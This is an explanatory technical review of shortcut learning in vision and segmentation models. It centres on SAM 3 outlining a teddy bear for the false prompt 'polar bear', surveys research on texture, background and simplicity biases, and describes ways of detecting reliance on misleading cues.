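# Shortcut learning in vision models: when a segmentation model draws an accurate mask for the wrong concept

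## What a shortcut is, and what it means to segment from a text prompt

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to learn a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on other data, because the rule relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. In computer vision, the cue may be a texture, background, outline or material. In text-prompted segmentation, a user types a word or phrase and a model marks the pixels of whatever the phrase names. A model that relies on a shortcut can trace an object almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the object is. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, replaced the background of a teddy bear photograph with a snowy scene and left the toy unchanged. SAM 3, a segmentation model that Meta released in November 2025, outlined the toy when given the phrase "teddy bear", but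 it also outlined the toy, with high confidence, when given "polar bear".

The picture, from a test set of edited images called CAFE, is an illustration rather than a typical result. On the 593 images whose edit changed only the surroundings, SAM 3 accepted the false phrase 7.9% of the time. These errors are still easy to overlook because most segmentation metrics are based on how accurate the outline is.

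### Shortcuts among other decision rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define "shortcut" fairly precisely and illustrate the definition with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. But because it had learned to rely on position, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape.

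Many other rules could have separated the two classes, at least for a while. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules by the point at which they break down:

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures with a changed layout or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall of individual training pictures (overfitting) | works | fails | fails |
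| Position in the frame | works | works | fails when the shapes move |
| Number of white pixels | works | works | fails when sizes vary |
| Shape | works | works | works |

Shape is the intended rule, and the rules based on position and pixel count are the shortcuts. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels gives the right answer until someone varies the size.

Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers normally split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so any coincidence in the training set recurs in the test set. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). A model can get a perfect score on them by using position, pixel count or shape. Only out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training set, can show which one it uses.

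Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, either. Shape counts as the intended rule because people classify stars and moons that way, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice is "in the eye of the beholder". So anyone who calls an error a shortcut is also judging what the model should have learned. That judgement is harder for phrases than for stars, because people can dispute what a phrase means.

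The same thing happens in photographs, though less cleanly. Cows usually stand on grass, and a model that classifies them well can fail on a cow on a beach. A model can also label a green hillside with no animals on it "herd of grazing sheep". Geirhos and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that had learned to recognize which hospital took a scan from signs such as a metal token in the image. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well, but the model performed worse on scans from new hospitals.

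The model misses the cow on the beach, where the cue is absent, and reports an object that isn't there on the empty hillside, where the cue is present. The teddy bear looks like the hillside case, with snow in place of grass, but one picture isn't enough to confirm that. The toy also has the outline of a bear, so SAM 3 might have accepted "polar bear" for it even in a living room. Showing that the snow caused the error requires comparing the model's answers on the edited photograph and the original.

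### Masks, overlap and confidence

A segmentation model returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to an object. The standard measure of a mask's fit is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted mask and the true mask divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose the teddy bear occupies 10,000 pixels and the model marks 9,500, of which 9,000 lie on the toy. The union is 10,000 + 9,500 − 9,000 = 10,500 pixels, so the IoU is 9,000 / 10,500, or about 0.86. IoU falls quickly as the overlap shrinks. A mask of the right size that lies only half on the toy scores 5,000 / 15,000, or about 0.33.

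Whether a mask counts as a match depends on an IoU cut-off. The usual scoring scheme averages results over cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (Dabaja and Celik, 2026) applies this scheme to aerial photographs. Liang and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.3, which is enough to tell whether a mask is on the edited object.

Each mask also comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user or developer sets a threshold and discards every mask that scores below it. If no masks remain, the model has abstained. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) introduced the model in *SAM 3* and graded only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, reasoning that people who deploy a model also need a fixed threshold. SAM 3's score includes an estimate of whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image, so a low estimate can put every mask below the threshold.

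Liang and colleagues pair each image with two phrases. A positive prompt correctly names something in the image ("teddy bear"). A misleading prompt names something that a visible cue suggests but that is false of the image ("polar bear"). Write s for the confidence score, t for the confidence threshold and τ for the IoU cut-off. On the positive prompt the model succeeds if

IoU ≥ τ and s ≥ t,

and on the misleading prompt it succeeds if

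s < t,

whatever the shape of the mask. Plain IoU is of little use for the misleading prompt. The true mask for "polar bear" is empty, so anything the model returns has an IoU of 0 with it, a neat outline as much as a ragged one. Liang and colleagues therefore compare the false mask with the outline of the teddy bear. That comparison tells them where the mask landed; the verdict that it is false comes from the phrase.

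### From fixed categories to phrases

For years, segmentation models worked from a fixed list of categories. They had to label each object they outlined and could mislabel it, but users couldn't ask them to find anything that wasn't on the list. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in April 2023, has no such list. Users click on points to include or exclude, draw a box or supply a rough mask, and the model outlines the object there (Jiang, Li and Cheng, 2025, *Prompt Engineering in the Segment Anything Model*). SAM 2 extended the method to video. SAM 3 accepts short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object.

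Some systems took text prompts before SAM 3. The original definition of SAM's task included text prompts, though Carion and colleagues note that these "were not fully developed". Grounded SAM passed a phrase to a detector, which drew boxes, and then passed the boxes to SAM. Researchers had also defined generalised referring expression segmentation, a task in which a description may match no object. SAM 3 used a single model to produce masks from a phrase, and was trained on millions of different phrases.

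Jiang and colleagues write that clicks and boxes specify "where to segment", while text specifies "what to segment". When a user clicks on something, the model only has to find the edge of that thing, whatever it is called. When the prompt is a phrase, the model has to determine whether the phrase is true of the image, and the right response may be no mask. Carion and colleagues therefore divide the task into localisation and a yes-or-no classification, "is the object present?" They admit that the question does not always have a clear answer. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, some phrases are a matter of taste ("cozy"), and people who agree that an image shows a mirror may disagree over whether the mirror includes its frame.

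### Localisation quality and semantic grounding

Localisation quality is how closely a mask fits the object's true outline. Semantic grounding is whether the model responds to a prompt only where the image shows the concept named. A model can do well at one and badly at the other.

Localisation and grounding are both good when SAM 3 outlines the toy for "teddy bear", but grounding fails when it returns the same accurate outline for "polar bear". This failure can also occur on unedited images. Dabaja and Celik ran SAM 3 on ordinary aerial photographs, and in one of a wind farm it drew boxes around the windmills for the word "airplane". They suggest that the blades look like wings and a fuselage from above, which would make shape the misleading cue, but they did not check this by examining the model's internal features.

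A less dramatic failure is to ground a phrase correctly but localise the object poorly. To exclude errors from false prompts, Dabaja and Celik also scored SAM 3 on the word "vehicle" with its answers suppressed on every photograph that contained no vehicle. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a model for finding the objects and ranking correct finds above false ones. It was 41.4 when a box needed an IoU of only 0.5 with the vehicle, and 21.5 when averaged over cut-offs up to 0.95, so about half the score depended on accepting loose boxes. They suspect the cause is the shadows that vehicles cast, which SAM 3 seems to have trouble separating from the vehicles.

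A model fails at both abilities when it accepts a false phrase and also marks the wrong place, as SAM 3 would have if it had outlined a snowdrift for "polar bear". Liang and colleagues found that SAM 3 accepted the prompt but missed the edited object on 0.7% of misleading prompts, compared with 11.1% for Grounded SAM 2, a later version of the two-model pipeline.

A model can also make the opposite error and reject a phrase that is true. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, ran SAM 3 on photographs of transparent objects. It accepted "glass" on 93% of them and "see-through object" on 1%. They also read out the map of matching pixels that SAM 3 computes before it applies its estimate of whether the concept is present. The map's IoU with the true region was 0.88 for "glass" and 0.84 for "see-through object", so SAM 3 had located the objects about equally well under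 both names. Photographs of camouflaged animals gave a similar result. SAM 3 accepted the animal's own name on 67% of the images and "camouflaged animal" on 6%, while the IoU of the maps was 0.80 and 0.77.

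## How training leads vision models to rely on misleading cues

Most research on how shortcuts form concerns image classifiers, which choose one label for a whole picture. At each training step, the classifier scores a batch of labelled images, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and gradient descent adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to lower the loss. A shortcut can form whenever a cue in the training images predicts the label. A model that uses the cue can have as low a loss as one that recognises the object, and gradient descent moves fastest towards using whichever of the two is easier to extract from the images.

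Photographs contain many misleading cues. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, covered up the objects in photographs of nine kinds of thing, from dogs to musical instruments, and trained classifiers on the backgrounds alone. The classifiers labelled roughly 40–50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Small patches of surface carry even more information. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a network that received only squares of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate one square to another. Its top five predictions still included the right label for 70% of the test photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

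The loss depends on a model's predictions, not on how the model reached them. If grass appears behind nearly every cow in the training set and behind almost nothing else, a grass detector and a cow detector have almost the same loss. Only the few images of cows on beaches distinguish them.

### A shortcut in two weights

Logistic regression is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The true feature, x₁ = 0.2y, always has the same sign as the label but is small. The shortcut feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of examples. The model computes a score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are weights, and predicts the sign of f. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yf)).

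Gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

σ(−yf) · y · xᵢ, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The factor σ(−yf) is close to 1 for an example the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it gets confidently right. If both weights start at zero, the factor is 0.5 for every example, and the first gradients (with the sign turned so that a positive number raises the weight) are

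true feature: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

shortcut: 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45.

After one step of size 1, the weights are 0.1 on the true feature and 0.45 on the shortcut. An example labeled +1 whose shortcut points the wrong way gets a score of 0.2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.45 = −0.43, so the model misclassifies it. A larger or smaller step would scale the score without changing its sign. The model is now right on the 95% of examples where the two features agree and wrong on the rest, although it would be right on all of them if it used only the true feature.

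Further training corrects this, but slowly. As the shortcut's weight grows, the model becomes more confident about the 95%, and those examples contribute less to both gradients. After about 40 steps of size 1, the gradient on the true feature has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.02. The exceptions still push the true feature's weight up and the shortcut's weight down, and after roughly 600 steps the model classifies them correctly.

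That correction depends entirely on the training examples in which the shortcut does not match the label. Without them, the shortcut's weight would be exactly five times the true feature's after every step. The model would then misclassify any later example in which the two indicated different labels, however long it had trained.

### Simple features and starved ones

In the example, training favoured the misleading cue because the true feature was faint. In images, the intended feature is more often at a disadvantage because it is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour needs roughly a single cut-off to settle most cases and fails only on polar bears, while shape settles nearly all cases but needs a more complicated rule. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by how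 many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs when it uses only that feature.

They then built datasets in which one feature could separate the classes with a single straight cut and the others needed four, though each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to break its link with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but barely changed when they shuffled all the complex features at once. They also trained networks on composite pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks, and these networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

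Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that no rule based on it could exceed 95% accuracy, but the networks still relied on it exclusively instead of switching to the complex features. Two standard remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not remove the preference for the simple feature.

These results come from artificial data, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that they hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such studies used semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a "feature". They supply a definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can count how many straight pieces a decision boundary would need to separate "has fur" or "is a bear" in real photographs, so the claim that texture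 is simpler than shape is plausible but has not been measured.

Simplicity bias explains which cue a network learns first, and gradient starvation explains why it may never learn the others as well. When a network already classifies an image correctly from one feature, that image adds almost nothing to the gradient for the other features, which is why the gradient shrank from 0.1 to 0.02 in the logistic example. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features depriving rare ones of gradient. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a theory.

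Their definition compares networks at the end of training. Write s₁ for the strength of feature 1 in the training data and z₂* for how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. They prove that this happens whenever feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the same training examples carry both. The proof covers two classes, two features and extremely wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

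A small change in the training data can make a network ignore a useful feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points just enough to leave a narrow straight gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large output scores did, because it stopped the network from becoming so confident based on one feature. They add that starvation, the neglect of weaker features, can be useful when the dominant feature is just as reliable in the test data, because it protects against overfitting.

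### The classic evidence from photographs

Geirhos and colleagues made texture the standard example of a shortcut with an experiment that put texture and shape in conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started only from objects and textures that all four of their test networks recognised separately. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories, and were told there was no right answer.

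Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional neural network (CNN), and 17–43% for the other three CNNs.

They also repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%. Because the architecture was the same, the standard network's preference for texture must have come largely from the original photographs. The new network labelled 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%.

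Images from wildlife cameras provide evidence that classifiers can rely on backgrounds. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from 20 fixed cameras in the American Southwest, each of which photographs animals against the same background. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the locations. It mislabelled 19.1% of animals photographed at those locations on other days and 41.0% of animals at nine new locations. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it can't explain much of the difference.

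They then cropped the pictures to a box around the animal. The error rates fell to 8.1% at the training locations and 19.6% at new ones, which was still more than double. The boxes contained some background, and the new locations also differed in camera angle and light. So the experiment shows that the classifier had learned something specific to the training locations, but not how much of it was scenery.

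Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of their photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The new background came from another picture of the same class in one set of images and from a picture of a random class in the other. Both sets had the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. The difference was 6–14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for networks trained only on the study's nine classes.

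Pasting an object onto a new background lowers accuracy even when the background matches the object's class. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with a new background of the right class and 76.3% with a random one. The 6-point gap between the two pasted versions is therefore a better estimate of the loss caused by misleading backgrounds than the roughly 20-point drop from the original pictures.

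The network did much worse with the most misleading background for each object than with an average one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. Training on random backgrounds made a network 17.3 percentage points more accurate on the random-background test, but again somewhat less accurate on the original photographs.

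A newer experiment varies how poorly the background suits the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) ranked pairs of ImageNet classes by how differently ten trained classifiers represent them, then pasted objects onto backgrounds from near and distant classes. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9–19 points between the nearest and most distant backgrounds. However, the ranking depends on classifiers, and the accuracy curves had different shapes when distance was based on the meanings of the class names instead. Some backgrounds, mostly human-made surroundings, made objects easier to recognise as the mismatch increased.

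Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal processing of one of the models, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines them into one answer. In some of its errors, many individual patches supported the correct answer. A model can therefore mislabel an object despite having usable evidence of what it is.

### Preferring a cue and needing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) directly challenged the texture result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 ordinary photographs, without putting cues in conflict. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces; a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the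 images to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each model, and the group of 20 people, retained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
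| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

According to these figures, the basic ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture, and a better training recipe removes much of that dependence. The training data also matter, since Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture depended more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

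Both findings about ResNet-50 can be true because the two tests measure different things. The logistic model shows this after its first step, when its weights are 0.1 and 0.45. When the features conflict, it follows the shortcut every time, so its preference for the shortcut would look complete in a conflict test. Setting x₂ to zero removes the shortcut. The score for a positive example is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is still positive, and accuracy rises from 95% to 100%. A suppression test would therefore lead to the conclusion that the model doesn't need the shortcut, which is true as long as the other feature is present and nothing contradicts it.

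The stimuli differ too. Burgert and colleagues argue that the repainted images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, giving it more area than the shape, and that the "texture" includes colours and bits of outline. They also suspect that the silhouette icons on the answer buttons biased people towards shape. These criticisms are fair, but their own test has a similar weakness. By their measurements, a smoothing filter at nearly the same setting left about half of an image's texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. The 80% and 28% figures therefore come from removing different amounts of each cue. Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges, which might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. In a second experiment, on several datasets, they report similar patterns with other filters.

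Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often couldn't identify the cues in the repainted images either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. The researchers then made new images that show a shape or a texture by itself, in classes where that cue is distinctive, and agreement rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49, almost exactly even, on the new ones.

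That finding makes the broader claim that CNNs are texture detectors by nature look untenable, but it doesn't quite overturn the 2018 result. Tests using images with one cue at a time measure which cues a network can recognise, and a network that recognises shape and texture equally well could still follow texture when the two conflict. The conflict result is more relevant to text-prompted segmentation, because a misleading prompt applies to a picture that contains both the object and the cue.

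### Models trained on images and captions

CLIP and its successors learn from images paired with captions collected from the web. They place pictures and phrases in a common space and classify a picture by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a truck", lies closest to it. A caption can contain far more information about a picture than a single label, so this training might weaken shortcuts.

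Some evidence on texture supports this. CLIP's row in the table above is very close to the human one, and Kim and colleagues found that all three OpenCLIP models they tested, which are openly available versions of CLIP, favored shape on their new images. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) used the original cue-conflict images to test models that answer questions about pictures or caption them. They showed that the wording of a prompt can shift a model's balance between shape and texture.

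In an experiment by Bersch and colleagues, CLIP lost accuracy as backgrounds became less related to the objects, just as the ordinary classifiers did. This reliance on backgrounds is hard to measure because changes in viewpoint, size or position can also lower accuracy. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) therefore varies these factors one at a time and uses the resulting images to test 18 versions of CLIP.

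Whether larger models do better depends on how many cues mislead them at once. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available image-text models. In one test, CelebA, the task is to identify whether a person's hair is blonde, and the misleading cue is gender. In the other, UrbanCars, the task is to identify whether a car is a city type or a country type, and the two misleading cues are the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The researchers split each test into groups by correct answer and cue, then scored each model by its accuracy on its worst group. The table shows how closely the scores on each test track model size and training set size, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

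| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, one cue (CelebA) | Worst group, two cues (UrbanCars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

A higher overall score is a poor predictor of performance on the two-cue test. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars group, where random guessing would score 50%.

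Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it averaged 4.2 points worse, but it was better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average drop looks more like noise than harm from size. The correlation of 0.05 also depends on the phrases used, and was 0.19 with a set of 80 templates instead of one. Size seems to help mainly when the cues point to the correct answer. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars whose background and companion object both matched the answer, and 0.16 when neither did.

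Better training data looks more promising, although the evidence for careful selection is weaker than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. They highlight a gap of 25 points on UrbanCars between a filtered dataset and an unfiltered one of similar size, but those figures are averages over different sets of models. Their comparison of DataComp-1B, which is filtered, with CommonPool-1B, which is not, is closer to a fair test because both come from the same family of web data at the same scale. Filtering raised average ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 77.3% but had no measurable effect on shortcut reliance, as accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group averaged 62.0% for both datasets.

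*From What to How* (2025) examined the internal components behind CLIP's confident answers and found more than 220 failures. Some came from misleading visual cues, and others came from words with two meanings ("crane" the bird or the machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or writing in the picture. The results also suggest a trade-off, because CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than conventional classifiers did but handled ambiguous words and visible text much worse. Larger versions of CLIP did better on the visual cues, which fits the one-cue result from Sarridis and colleagues better than the two-cue result.

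That comparison is between two kinds of model, so it doesn't show that removing one weakness caused the other. But the new weaknesses do follow from the method. A segmenter that takes phrases can confuse two meanings of "crane", while a classifier with a fixed list of numbered categories can't, because it doesn't take the word as input.

### Texture and shape in SAM

Far fewer studies examine which cues segmentation models use, and *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) describes the question as underexplored. It reviews one earlier study that found that training a network to outline individual objects gives it a slight preference for shape, and another that found that segmentation models need both shape and texture. The preference for shape is plausible because a patch of texture may be enough to identify a zebra but can't show where one zebra ends and the next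 begins, so a loss that scores outlines rewards reliance on texture less.

*TextureSAM* (2025) argues that SAM relies too much on shape, and retrains it to rely more on texture. Part of its argument is that SAM uses a vision transformer, and that transformers favour overall shape while CNNs favour texture. The suppression results weaken that part of the argument, since a plain vision transformer and a well-trained ResNet-50 had nearly the same profile. *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (2024) used the texture findings in CNNs as a reason to test SAM and similar models on objects that branch like trees and on objects that barely stand out from their surroundings, where outlines are hardest to follow.

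These studies concern where SAM draws edges when a user points at an object, a task that a preference for outlines would help with. When the prompt is text, the same preference could make a model mask the wrong kind of object because its outline resembles that of the object named. This may be why SAM 3 marked windmills as airplanes.

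## How reliance on a shortcut is detected

SAM 3 may have marked windmills as airplanes because of their outline, but an accuracy score can't test that guess. A test has to separate the cue from the right answer. Researchers can do this by choosing images in which the two don't match, editing the cue, hiding the rest of the input, or examining the model's internal features. They developed most of these methods for classifiers, which return one label, and some need adjusting for a model that returns a mask.

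### Test sets split by cue and label

Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the suspected cue is the background. Labelling every test picture by both bird and background gives four groups. A model that relies on the background does well on the two groups where the background matches the bird and badly on the other two. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on its lowest-scoring group.

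*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents such a test, Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most birds in the training set appear in their usual surroundings. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists each group's share. The table below applies those shares to 10,000 test pictures and an invented model.

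| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7,300 | 7,154 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 380 | 228 | 60% |
| Waterbird on land | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Waterbird on water | 2,200 | 2,090 | 95% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,508 | 95.1% |

If the model got every waterbird on land wrong, its average would still be 94.7%.

Real networks have similar gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the usual way averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds but scored 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, the hair-colour test in which gender is the misleading cue, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly in training, so the gaps did not appear in training accuracy. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the Waterbirds average fell only to 95.7%, while worst-group accuracy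 fell to 21.3%.

The method needs a cue label for every test image, so somebody must already suspect the cue. It also depends on small groups. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so the 41.1% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A group can also be too broad. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group, for example by altering the mix of bird species, the performance of one training method that had looked robust dropped by about 34.7%.

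If a test includes only images in which the cue misleads, a model can score well by doing the opposite of what the cue suggests, which is also a shortcut. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) uses 900 clips of people speaking, and in 620 of them the words alone suggest the wrong answer. Reversing the answers of a model that reads only the words solves 94.4% of those clips but 0.7% of the other 280. This shortcut can be detected only by scoring the model on the ordinary clips too.

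A low score on one group doesn't prove that the cue caused it. In CelebA's unedited photographs, blond men may differ from blonde women in hair length, lighting or pose as well as gender. Waterbirds gives stronger evidence because its backgrounds were deliberately chosen.

### Editing one cue

Researchers often call reliance on an unintended cue a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them. A counterfactual edit is like hiding the questioner's face, because it removes one cue from an image and leaves the rest unchanged.

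Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this idea into a score. They trained networks to sort X-rays of hands by age group, after pasting a hospital's tag onto the training images of children before puberty. Write f(x) for the class the network predicts for image x, x + c for the same image with the cue added, and j for the class that the cue accompanied in training. The score is

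P[ f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ],

the share of images that move into class j when the tag appears, among those the network had placed elsewhere. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tried.

The edit can add the cue or remove it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) pasted a patch beside some of the dogs in the training pictures, then tested the model on ships with the patch and dogs without it. Accuracy on both fell as the patch became more common among the training dogs. Adding the cue is more relevant to false masks, because the model's error is accepting something that isn't in the image.

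A cue that accompanies a label in training may have no effect on a model's results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes classifiers trained on paired sounds, such as birds with wind and dogs with a clock, and compares each classifier's results with and without the second sound. Removing the wind made the bird classifier worse, but removing the clock made no significant difference to the dog classifier.

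The unedited image is a necessary control but not a sufficient one, because editing can disturb a model whatever the edit depicts. The remedy is a second edit that changes just as much of the image but leaves the cue alone. If A₀ is the accuracy on unedited images, A₁ the accuracy after the cue edit and A₂ the accuracy after the irrelevant edit, the effect of the cue is

(A₀ − A₁) − (A₀ − A₂) = A₂ − A₁.

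In Xiao and colleagues' background experiment, the irrelevant edit was to paste objects onto backgrounds of the right class. A comparison model can also show whether the edit itself changes a model's answers. The pasted tag did not affect the answers of Adebayo and colleagues' normal networks, so pasting alone did not explain the changes in the other networks' answers. But training a comparison model is impractical when the original is as large as SAM 3.

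Testing the teddy bear in the snow would therefore take at least three pictures: the original, the snowy version and one where the background is changed just as much, but to something neutral, such as a kitchen. If SAM 3 accepted "polar bear" only in the snow, the snow would be responsible. If it accepted the phrase in all three pictures, that would point to the toy itself. If it accepted the phrase in both edited pictures but not the original, that would point to the editing.

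### Showing the model part of the input

A partial-input test hides the object and keeps the cue. One version trains a new model on the cue alone, as Xiao and colleagues did with backgrounds, to test whether the cue predicts the label in that dataset. Another version gives these images to the model under test, to check whether that model can predict the label from the cue alone. Neither version shows what the model does when given the full image.

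In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on complete images, then tested them on images with the medically relevant region removed and on images showing only that region. The classifiers did better with the region removed.

In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) replaced every pixel of each bird with the average colour and gave the pictures to segmentation models. Models trained on pictures in which bird and background usually matched still marked the birds' positions with an IoU of roughly 0.80 or more. Achara and colleagues conclude that the background alone can reveal where the bird is. A simpler explanation is that the models follow the outline of the flat patch, which is exactly the bird's outline. Covering the bird with a rectangle would remove that clue.

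When a test combines images with text, researchers can also withhold the image. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models that received only the text of four-option questions averaged 40.96%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With everything available they scored about 70–80%, so the text could account for roughly a third of their improvement over guessing. Given only the answer options, they averaged 29.96%.

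A model can score well without images even when the test isn't faulty. On *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese questions with pictures, commercial models averaged 51.47% without the pictures, compared with 25.92% for guessing. The paper attributes this to ordinary test-taking, such as eliminating unlikely options, and not to leaked answers. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) looks for patterns in the questions themselves by training a text-only model on part of the test and scoring it on the rest. The training raised the model's accuracy by 17.9 and 13.1 points on two tests whose questions follow templates. The gain was small on MMMU, a test that draws on specialist knowledge, although GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image.

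The equivalent check for text-prompted segmentation is to give a language model only the phrases and ask which are false. If "polar bear" appears only as a misleading prompt, a segmentation model could learn to reject it without using the image.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map assigns each pixel a share of the credit for a model's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one way to compute such a map, starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance R among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions z:

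R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j.

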